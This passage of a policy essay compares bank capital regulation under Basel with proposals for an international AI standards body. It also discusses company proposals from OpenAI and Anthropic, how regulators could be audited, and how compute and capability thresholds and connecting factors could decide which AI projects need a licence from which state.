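On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a new version, under which the largest banks would calculate their ratios once instead of twice and keep their own models only for trading risk (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). The agencies expected capital in the banking system to fall modestly but stay well above its level before the crisis (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026).

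Two Federal Reserve officials described the proposals very differently. Michael Barr, who had led the earlier attempts and was the only governor to vote against the new one, counted more than 20 material ways in which the proposals fell below the Basel standard. His *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026) gave the most space to trading risk. The Basel text uses a standard calculation as a floor under banks' models. The American proposal drops that floor and makes the standard calculation a ceiling, so a bank would never need more capital than the standard method requires but could need much less. If regulators treated the home loans in the earlier example that way, the second bank's requirement could stay at 0.8 billion, and no model could raise it above 2.8 billion. Barr put the total cut for the largest banks at 4.8 per cent of their common equity requirement, including planned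 changes to stress tests, and feared a "race to the bottom" among countries.

In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (Bowman, 2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended departing from Basel. She called the deviations modest and argued that regulators should ask whether a rule matches the risk, not whether it matches the international text. Some deviations were unavoidable, she said, because US law bars regulators from relying on credit ratings. In her view, the most significant deviation makes the American rules stricter than Basel, since banks abroad may still use their own models for lending and American banks would pay more without them. She said that if the Basel Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part at all.

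Both officials are partly right. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that the proposal is stricter than the standard in some places and looser in others. But its net effect is to cut capital requirements, and Bowman's strictest example does not show that the looser trading rules are sound. A bank with a large trading business and few loans would gain from most of these changes.

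Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected to complete the rules by the end of the year. According to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), bankers no longer expect large changes to the text, though they are still lobbying against a charge on unused credit lines. Banks now hold no capital against lines that they can cancel at any time, and the proposal would make them hold capital against 10 per cent of each such line.

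The EU and Britain had meanwhile been watching the United States and each other. In January 2025 the PRA delayed the British rules by a year, because it did not know when other major jurisdictions would act and because the government wanted to protect competitiveness and growth (PRA's *PS1/26* (2026)). The PRA confirmed the new date in January 2026 and gave banks that use their own models for trading risk another year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026).

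The European Commission postponed the trading rules twice. According to the Council of the EU, the second postponement, in June 2025, was the last that EU law allowed. The Commission will therefore let the rules apply on time, but in June 2026 it adopted a multiplier that will offset any rise in banks' capital requirements for trading risk for three years, until the end of 2029. The banking lobby group AFME (2026) welcomed the decision.

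EU law phases in the output floor until 2030. Until the end of 2032, it also lets member states allow banks to apply a 10 per cent risk weight to the safest part of some home loans when calculating the floor, which reopens much of the gap the floor was meant to close. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments* is therefore generous in describing the EU as having "fully implemented" all the other standards.

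The Commission began consulting on the European multiplier in November 2025, four months before the American proposal, so Europe was reacting to American delay rather than to a weak American text. The dates therefore do not quite fit the idea that the multiplier was the first step in Barr's race to the bottom. Uncertainty about one large member was enough to hold up the others, and no procedure existed for setting a new common date.

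### What peer pressure achieved

Supporters of the Basel model can point to its wide adoption. The committee persuaded every large financial centre to adopt the same minimum without a treaty or ratification by any parliament. Many countries outside the committee copied the rules, partly because investors and foreign regulators use them as a benchmark, and partly because the EU's equivalence decisions compare other countries' bank rules with its own. Large international banks' common equity, measured by the Basel III definition, rose from about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13 per cent in the early 2020s, though stress tests and nervous investors also contributed to the increase. Even Bowman, who threatened to reconsider American membership, recommended her proposal as a step towards fulfilling a US commitment.

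A sceptic can answer that countries returned to national discretion whenever the common rule would have cost an important domestic industry money. Japan changed how banks valued their shares, the EU kept its discounts after receiving the worst grade on record, and the United States spent years failing to apply a standard it had helped to write. National authorities also decided which banks the standards covered. The committee wrote them for internationally active banks, and in 2019 US regulators let all but the very largest banks ignore unrealised losses on many of their bonds when calculating their capital. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $200 billion in assets, had such losses when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. The March 2026 proposal would make banks of its size count most of these losses after a five-year transition.

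Credit Suisse is the more uncomfortable case, because it was plainly an international bank and reported a common equity ratio of 14.1 per cent at the end of 2022. Three months later the Swiss government had to arrange its sale to UBS because customers had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses. A capital ratio does not measure customers' confidence. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised the national regulator for granting the bank generous relief from capital requirements in 2017.

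No member of the Basel Committee has openly gone below the 8 per cent minimum, and every dispute since 1988 has been about how to calculate it. The same could happen with an AI standard. States might all require a model to pass a certain test but differ over who runs it, how hard the tester tries to draw out dangerous behaviour and which models are exempt. A treaty would not solve this by itself, but it could set the method of measurement as well as the required score. The Basel Committee standardised its method only partially and late.

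The informal method would also suit governments that refuse new treaties. Microsoft expects AI governance to depend on a web of formal and informal bodies, and a committee of AI regulators could start work without a signed treaty or a Senate vote. But it might lack the pressure that produced the 1988 accord, which came from the United States and Britain. Both countries wanted stricter rules, and they controlled the two markets that every international bank needed. The United States again has the strongest position in AI, since many leading developers are American, but its government rejects any global scheme of control.

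## Proposals for an international AI standards body

No international organisation yet does for AI what ICAO does for aviation or the IMO does for shipping. Researchers, lawyers and AI companies have proposed several such bodies, and most of the proposals draw on ICAO, the IMO or financial regulation. The proposals differ mainly on whether the common standards should lead to a licence that a regulator can refuse.

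### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed design, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave them to supervise companies. The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators. Each state would put the standards into law, and its own regulator would license and inspect developers. The IAIO would then check whether the law matched the standards and whether the regulator could reliably enforce it. Other states could refuse to buy AI products from an uncertified state or to sell it specialised chips.

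In the three-state case, B licenses anyone who fills in a form, so it would fail the check. C could then keep the model out and A could withhold chips, both citing an outside body's finding as the reason.

To earn a certificate, a state might have to issue three kinds of licence. One of these, a model licence, would apply to frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator its training plan, data and hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the training ran on the declared hardware.

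A company licence would require the developer to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed earlier rules. A data-centre licence would apply to operators with more than, for example, 1,000 specialised chips. These operators could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers, and they would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. This licence would change the most in B, where data centres would have to start turning away unlicensed developers.

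The proposal would let a developer evaluate its own model. This term is weak because a regulator can lose track of the work it delegates, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing's employees. The figures were only examples, and Trager and colleagues expected the computing threshold to need regular adjustment. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released a few months earlier, had already used about twenty times the threshold amount.

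### Who would write the standards

Trager and colleagues compared two ways of setting standards and checking compliance. In forestry, the Forest Stewardship Council sets the standards, more than forty separate organisations inspect forests and firms against them, and another body checks the inspectors. In aviation and shipping, a single organisation writes the standards and audits states. They chose the aviation arrangement for AI, which avoids one problem that classification societies had because a state cannot switch to a more lenient auditor.

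The proposal for an IAIO leaves open whether it should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private groups. Private bodies can act faster, but governments complain that they have too little say in them, as many do about ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names. A UN agency would have more legitimacy, but the permanent members of the Security Council have less in common on AI than on civil aviation or stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and their disputes could paralyse it.

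For the governing board, Trager and colleagues pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. The IAIO could likewise reserve some seats for states with leading AI industries and others for states without them.

Much of the expertise needed to write AI standards belongs to the few companies that would have to obey them. ICAO has a similar problem and brings in industry experts through technical panels, but secrecy makes the problem harder for AI. To set a sensible limit in FLOP, people need to know how much capability a developer can get from each operation, and a company that had learned to train with a tenth of the computation would want to hide this from its rivals. The IAIO could restrict such information to a few staff bound by non-disclosure agreements, as the IAEA does with intelligence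 from governments. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why it was necessary, but Trager and colleagues conceded that this would probably persuade fewer governments.

### National inspectors and a monitoring service

Secrecy is also why they left the inspection of companies to national governments. A state's own officials would examine a developer's training methods and test results, while the IAIO would examine how the state regulates. They described the national agencies as a "firewall" that limits the flow of technical secrets to international staff, some of whom might pass them to rival governments.

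Smaller states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf. Its staff would do the technical work, and the home state would impose any penalties. This would spare the state the cost of building an agency and help states whose computer security was too weak to protect developers' data.

The drawback is that the IAIO would then be certifying states partly on the basis of its own inspections. Trager and colleagues suggested that certification might cost less in these cases, but an organisation that has inspected a company badly has a reason to overlook its own mistakes. They assigned inspection and certification to separate branches. Aviation separates them further, since regional bodies lend inspectors to states and ICAO audits the result.

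### What has happened since 2023

Trager and colleagues argued that similar regimes had worked elsewhere, noting that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. As with ICAO's own evidence, the fall cannot be credited to the regime alone, because aircraft and training improved over the same period.

Under the IAIO proposal, a global summit would start the process, and governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, but governments did not begin negotiating an IAIO there. Several governments instead set up AI safety institutes, which test models and share methods but do not certify each other's regulators.

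The proposal also assumed that the leading AI states would soon have domestic licensing "or a close substitute". The informal restrictions of June 2026 gave the United States a rough substitute, but they have no published criteria, so an outsider has nothing to certify. The closest official step is Norway and Finland's call for UN members to explore an institution of this kind.

### Altman's forum and Amodei's comparison with aviation

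OpenAI's position on an international body has changed. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues published a post that Trager and colleagues cite among the proposals for central inspection on the IAEA's model. In July 2026 Altman called in the Financial Times for a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules".

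Access to American models could be a strong incentive, but the forum would need a way to check who was following the rules. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant far more easily than a model in a data centre. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, advised the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

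Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for rules closer to those of the FAA, an approach SiliconANGLE describes as more prescriptive than Altman's forum. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, so under similar rules a government could presumably keep a model off the market. But the FAA is a national regulator, and Amodei's comparison is about what a government should demand from companies. A treaty would still have to set, as the Chicago Convention did, how much of that every other government must demand too.

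### OpenAI's standards without licences

OpenAI published a more specific plan, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026, two days before Altman addressed the Security Council. It asks the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three areas the standards could cover:

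- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and how much of a company's research runs without people
- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI proposed that work on the standards go through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and build on the network of safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya. It wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share standards while keeping their national authority.

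The comparison with aviation leaves out what makes ICAO's standards effective: audits and the risk that other countries will turn aircraft away. OpenAI's plan is closer to Basel's informal method, but it lacks Basel's deadlines and peer review.

Common measurements would still be useful. If developers and governments used the same definition to count incidents, C could compare reports from A and B. That would be a modest gain, but states could have it without settling the argument about licences.

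OpenAI has asked for more at home. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The request to Congress included independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It is unclear who could block a deployment at such a gate. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published in June, would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models but not "approve or block deployments", according to a journalist quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi).

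### The November proposals

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the test for the first would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

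To set the thresholds, OpenAI would combine other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, so a lower number means better prediction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. States argued for decades about how to calculate banks' capital ratios,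 even though those were easier to check.

InfoCom adds that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

Earlier that month, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, on the Just Security website, that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can take forms that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. If so, a treaty could regulate how developers work without its parties first agreeing on a test score that counts as safe. This would answer part of the argument from uncertainty.

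An older proposal, the Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, came from researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, in 2024. States would first join a treaty with general commitments and could then choose to accept stricter duties in separate protocols.

### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work and lost ground to competitors as a result. Common standards would place similar burdens on its rivals. OpenAI would also benefit from standards without licences, because only months earlier it had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

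OpenAI openly appeals to Washington's national interest. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company as writing that the United States would either shape the global framework or watch "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system take hold around it". Other governments may doubt that standards coordinated by an American agency will be neutral, even though OpenAI says they should not favour any country or company.

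Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an FAA-style approval process, because a large, well-funded developer can afford one more easily than a new competitor can. Chinese state media described Amodei's September call to slow AI development as a disguised attempt to hold China back, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). Two of the twelve people who wrote the IAIO proposal worked at Microsoft, which sells AI products worldwide and would save money if every country had the same rules.

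A proposal can be sound even if the companies backing it stand to gain. American and British banks had a commercial interest in the 1988 capital accord, yet the accord raised standards. Still, companies' interests help predict which parts of a proposal they will defend when negotiations get difficult. OpenAI has reason to defend the common measurements, and much less reason to support a regulator's power to refuse a licence.

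### The proposals on the four grades

Few of these proposals were drafted as treaty clauses, so the grades below describe what each would require if states turned it into one.

| Proposal | Must a state license? | Grade | Who checks the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Yes, for models, companies and data centres | 3 | The IAIO, through certification |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Not stated | None yet; access to models depends on following the rules | Not stated |
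| Amodei's FAA comparison | Yes, in effect, within one country | 3 if a treaty made the terms a minimum | Not stated |
| OpenAI's standards, September 2026 | No | Below 1 | Nobody |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | Not stated | 3 if states enforced them | Not stated |
| Model by Martin and Kelly | Depends on how states adopt it | Suited to 3, since outsiders could check the terms | Independent auditors could check the constraints |
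| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Not at first | Below 1 at first, possibly up to 3 in protocols | Depends on the protocol |

The IAIO reaches grade 3 in its structure, but its minimum standard is only partly written. The duty on data centres to refuse unlicensed customers is specific enough to check. Company licences require following "guidance on model sharing", but that duty is closer to grade 2 until somebody writes the guidance.

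### What an audit of an AI regulator would check

Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO assess whether a state has adopted the standards in law and whether it can enforce them. For enforcement, they point to the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews a country's anti-money-laundering laws and also judges its system against eleven intended outcomes. They do not say what an auditor would examine inside an AI regulator, but the aviation, shipping and banking audits suggest what this could include.

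| Subject | Evidence to ask for | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The statute, and examples of the regulator demanding documents, entering a site or suspending a licence | A model law that nobody has used |
| Staff | Payroll, vacancies, qualifications, recent employers, and the names of those who ran or repeated tests | Posts that exist only on an organisation chart |
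| Licence files | Every file from application to decision, with test results and the regulator's questions | The developer's own report with an approval stamp |
| Refusals | Refusals, withdrawn applications and added conditions, with dates and reasons | A refusal rate taken by itself |
| Enforcement | Inspections after licensing, incident reports, orders to correct faults, penalties, and proof that the faults were corrected | A low number of incidents, which may mean that nobody reports them |

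Judging by the aviation scores and Basel's grades, legal powers are the easiest part to audit. An AI auditor should still ask for an example of the regulator using its powers.

The number of licences a regulator refuses is hard to interpret as a test of its independence. Neither B's automatic approvals nor the blanket American refusals that Dean Ball described show that officials could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A good regulator may also refuse few licences, because developers fix problems or withdraw before a decision. The auditor therefore needs the regulator's reasons for its decisions, and should be able to find at least one case where the regulator's own questions changed what the developer did.

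The American episode would also have failed on staffing. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that senior officials dismissed CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. He added that he knew nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. These are one critic's claims, but an auditor could quickly check each against personnel records.

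A state can also get a respectable score while failing most of the questions about what its regulator does. Suppose the auditors ask 100 questions, of which 40 concern the law, 20 the staff, and 40 the licence files, refusals and enforcement. B passes all 40 questions on the law, 15 on staff and 10 of the rest. Its score is 65 per cent, only about four points below the world average in aviation, but it has passed only a quarter of the questions on licence files, refusals and enforcement. Separate scores for each area would show this, as would a rule that no state can earn a certificate if it scores below a set mark on enforcement.

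Enforcement will probably be the hardest part to get right. It is the weakest of ICAO's eight elements worldwide, and Basel's reviewers do not grade it. An AI regulator may have only three or four developers to supervise, so auditors may find no recent violation to examine. They could instead ask the regulator to show how it handled a minor breach, such as a late incident report, from discovery to correction.

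Recruiting staff will be nearly as hard. AI companies compete for the same evaluators and can pay them far more, and a regulator without evaluators has to accept the developer's tests. Auditors should therefore check whether the regulator has ever repeated a developer's test itself or paid someone independent to do so.

The IAIO proposal does not fully solve the problem of auditing licence files. Its firewall works if the international auditors read only laws and organisation charts, but the files would contain the test results and security arrangements the firewall is meant to protect. Auditors could read the files on the regulator's premises without taking copies, with the developer's technical methods blacked out. A state that still refused to open its files could be certified on its laws alone, and the certificate should record that.

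An audit body could get around some of the secrecy by adapting the Basel Committee's exercise with hypothetical loans. It could send every regulator the same invented application, with a planted fault such as a safety test that ended before the tester had seriously tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. Each regulator would return a decision and its reasons, so the auditors could compare how regulators judge the same facts without involving any company's secrets. The regulators would know it was a test and might take more care than usual, so the exercise could supplement a review of real files but not replace it.

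Governments would also have to choose between publishing scores, as ICAO does, and keeping findings confidential, as IMO does. They could compromise by publishing scores for each subject in the table and sending the detailed findings only to other parties. C could then see that B's licences deserved little trust, without learning how to break into the data centre.

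## Which AI projects need a licence, and from which state

Suppose states A, B and C adopt identical licence terms, but C requires a licence for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and B only above 10²⁶. A developer can then train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in B without meeting the shared terms, because B doesn't require a licence for it. States can also disagree about which of them should issue a licence. Suppose a company incorporated in A trains a model in B. If A licenses only training in data centres on its territory, and B licenses only companies incorporated there, neither will license the model, even if it is far above both thresholds.

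A treaty that sets the requirements for a licence also needs a scope trigger (the fact that makes a licence necessary) and a connecting factor (the link that makes one state responsible for issuing it).

### Triggers in current law

The laws in the table oblige developers to notify a regulator, assess risks or report incidents. None requires a licence, but legislators still had to decide which developers to cover. The model counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computation went into publicly known models. Its list ends with models released in mid-2025, so the counts are minimums. The last row comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of places that host no frontier developer.

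| Law | Trigger | Known models above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, or designation by the European Commission | 33, and 22 more that might be |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 2, before the revenue test |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same two tests | 2, before the revenue test |
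| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP plus other conditions, including how people use the system, or designation | At most 2 by computation |
| Fifteen other middle-power jurisdictions | A written description of the model, the kind of content it produces, or both | Impossible to count |

The two models above 10²⁶ FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so it may be below that threshold. When Epoch AI infers the figure from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would need the developer's own records for a model near the threshold.

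The counts have almost certainly grown since mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, and its growth rates imply about 77 above 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to be among the most capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model does not belong in that group. The Commission decides, and can also designate a model below the threshold as one of the most capable.

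Schwab and colleagues found a written definition of general-purpose AI in 17 of their 20 jurisdictions, but only the EU and South Korea use a threshold or a power of designation. In the other 15 jurisdictions, a developer has to judge whether a description fits. Of the 20 binding instruments in the survey, 15 impose duties without defining this class of model. If these states joined a treaty whose licensing duty applied to "advanced AI models", they could all comply and still license different developers.

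### What each trigger misses

The table compares four possible triggers with four ways in which a capable model can escape them.

| Trigger | Better training methods | Computation spent in use | Training on another model's outputs | Modified open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Misses more each year | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses nearly all |
| Measured capability | Still works | Works if testers allow enough computation | Still works | Works if someone tests the new version |
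| Developer's revenue | Still works | Still works | Misses small companies | Misses small companies |
| Spending on training | Misses more each year | Misses it | Misses it unless the limit is low | Misses nearly all |

Developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the EU's threshold in about two years at the lower rate and in under seven months at the higher one. A spending threshold weakens in the same way, and faster if chips also get cheaper.

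Developers can also add capability after training, by letting a model reason for longer or having it write many answers and keep the best. The threshold regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attach no duty to this computation. In one of Ansari's examples, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers once might take only 10²⁴ when it can make repeated attempts. California's total includes a developer's later fine-tuning, but not the computation used to answer users. A capability test would detect the added capability only if the testers gave the model as much time and as many tools as its users will. Even then, it might miss something. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the company's own one-off tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

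A third route is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers and acquires much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves distilled models out of its main analysis of how computation relates to capability, because the study is about frontier models. New York's legislature tried to cover them in a bill it passed in June 2025. Before later amendments, the bill set a spending threshold of $100 million for an ordinary frontier model but only $5 million for one distilled from a frontier model. The lower threshold works only if the regulator knows a model's origin, which a company that had copied a rival's model without permission would have reason to hide.

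Modified open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with legal duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For this model, that is less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or under 3 per cent of the threshold. Few modifiers will therefore reach the point at which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. Ansari warns, however, that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

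A lower limit for modifiers would cover thousands of people making harmless changes, and no regulator could test every version. It would be more practical to require the original developer to get a licence before publishing the weights. Evaluators would test the model with its safeguards removed, on the assumption that somebody will modify it.

Revenue is easy to audit, but it measures the company rather than the model. A revenue threshold would miss a government laboratory that sells nothing and a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few customers. California uses revenue more narrowly, to spare smaller developers some duties, and a treaty could do the same.

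Measured capability is the licensing trigger most closely tied to the danger. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no computing threshold. However, a developer can't measure a model before it exists, so this trigger comes too late for a licence to train. Governments also disagree about which tests to trust, which is an issue for the licence criteria.

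The triggers work best in sequence. Regulators can use planned training computation to identify large projects in advance, then use measured capability to decide whether a model needs a licence for release, however much computation it used. Designation would cover capable models below the computing threshold. The EU's presumption and designation power already follow this pattern in part, and Ansari also regards computing thresholds as a useful first screen that isn't sufficient on its own.

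### How a technical body could change the number

Any computation threshold in a treaty will go out of date, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. The complaint in Brussels is that the EU's threshold is too low. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models could cross it within months. But *The Closing Window* argues that regulators must lower a threshold once developers can train dangerous models with less computation.

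Whether the computation threshold for a licence should rise or fall over time depends on the licence's purpose. If the licence is meant for the few projects nearest the frontier, the threshold must rise as developers train larger models. Epoch AI's median projection is that 235 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but that only 11 a year will use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. If the licence is meant for a particular dangerous capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, the threshold must fall as training methods improve, even if hundreds of models then need a licence. The treaty has to state the purpose, because otherwise the technical body would settle a political question each time it changed the threshold.

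For the second purpose, the body could start from the relationship that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits to data:

*capability = k × log(training computation) + b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* rises as training methods improve. To keep the line at the same capability, the body would calculate

*log(new line) = log(old line) − (rise in b ÷ k)*

As an illustration, suppose that ten times the computation adds 10 points of capability, and that better methods have added 5 points in a year. The licensing threshold should then fall by half a power of ten, from 10²⁶ to about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower threshold would still miss distilled models, which the study excluded from its main fit.

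The treaty could set an initial number, a range within which the body may change it, and a review every six months. A change would take effect after, say, 60 days unless a third of the parties objected. This is a shorter version of the procedure for shipping safety rules. The parties would vote on larger changes. National laws would have to refer to the number currently in force, because otherwise each legislature would have to act on every change.

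A body with the power to change a threshold might not use it. EU law requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology makes that necessary, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and member governments had asked for one. A treaty could instead have the formula apply at each review unless the body votes against the result.

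### Five ways to choose the responsible state

In the three-state case, the developer is from A, trains in B and serves users in C. To compare the rules, we also assume that a cloud company from A runs the data centre in B and that the developer moves the finished model's weights to servers in C.

| Connecting factor | State that must license | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | A | The developer can incorporate elsewhere |
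| Place of training | B | B may have no staff who can judge the model |
| Control of the data centre | A, through the cloud company | The company may not know what its customer is training |
| Place where the weights are held | B during training, then C | The responsible state changes whenever the developer moves the files |
| Place of use | C | The duty begins only after training |

If all three states chose the same row, the developer would usually need one licence. If A licenses by place of incorporation and B by place of training, the developer needs two licences, and a third if C licenses by place of use. But if A licenses by place of training and B by place of incorporation, each state leaves licensing to the other, so the training run needs no licence. C's rule then applies only when the model reaches users in C, which may never happen if the developer keeps the model for its own research.

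Two licences burden a developer more than two reporting duties do. A developer can report the same facts to both regulators. OpenAI, for example, wrote one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both California's law and the EU's code of practice. But if one state approves a training run and the other refuses it, the developer cannot go ahead and satisfy both regulators.

The EU regulates models according to where they are used. The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). The EU's AI Office therefore supervises firms ranging from OpenAI to China's DeepSeek, and it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). This approach suits a large market with few frontier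 developers. The middle powers in the survey have almost no alternative, since they govern models built elsewhere by companies they "cannot license or tax" (Schwab and colleagues). The Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service for others, but this does not cover a model that a foreign developer uses only for research abroad.

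Under the other four rules a state can act earlier, but a developer can choose which state licenses it. Incorporating elsewhere takes lawyers and some paperwork, and shipowners have changed flags in a similar way for a century. Moving training is harder, since the developer has to find another data centre with enough chips and power. For an open-weight model, the location of the weights is the weakest basis for licensing, because once people in a hundred countries have downloaded copies, a hundred states would be responsible for licensing the same model.

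### Training across borders and rented computers

Suppose a developer splits a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally between data centres in B and a fourth state, D. If both states require a licence above 10²⁶ FLOP but count only the computation on their own territory, each counts 6 × 10²⁵ and the developer needs no licence from either. The treaty should therefore require each host state to count the whole run, including later stages of training in other countries, and to ask what the developer is doing elsewhere.

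Joint projects raise a similar question about who the developer is. According to the law firm Freshfields, when several organisations build a model together and put it on the EU market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself can be the provider. For a licence, it would be safer to hold every member responsible until they name a coordinator. Otherwise, they could appoint a small company in a lenient state.

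Many developers rent their computers, so the developer and the data centre's owner may belong to different states. The owner can still help a regulator, which is the premise of the data-centre licence in the IAIO proposal. Checking customers who are training models is practical because, as Ansari notes, they are typically large, identifiable and committed to long jobs. Checking is much harder once a model is in use, because it receives millions of short requests, many of them generated by software.

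A customer could still divide its run among several cloud companies, or use subsidiaries with different names, so that each company would see only an ordinary order. To detect this, cloud companies would have to report large orders to a regulator that could add them together, and regulators in different states would have to exchange the totals. These reports would not cover a developer that owns its data centre, so the host state would have to inspect the site.

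### One responsible state, a lead state, or any state able to act

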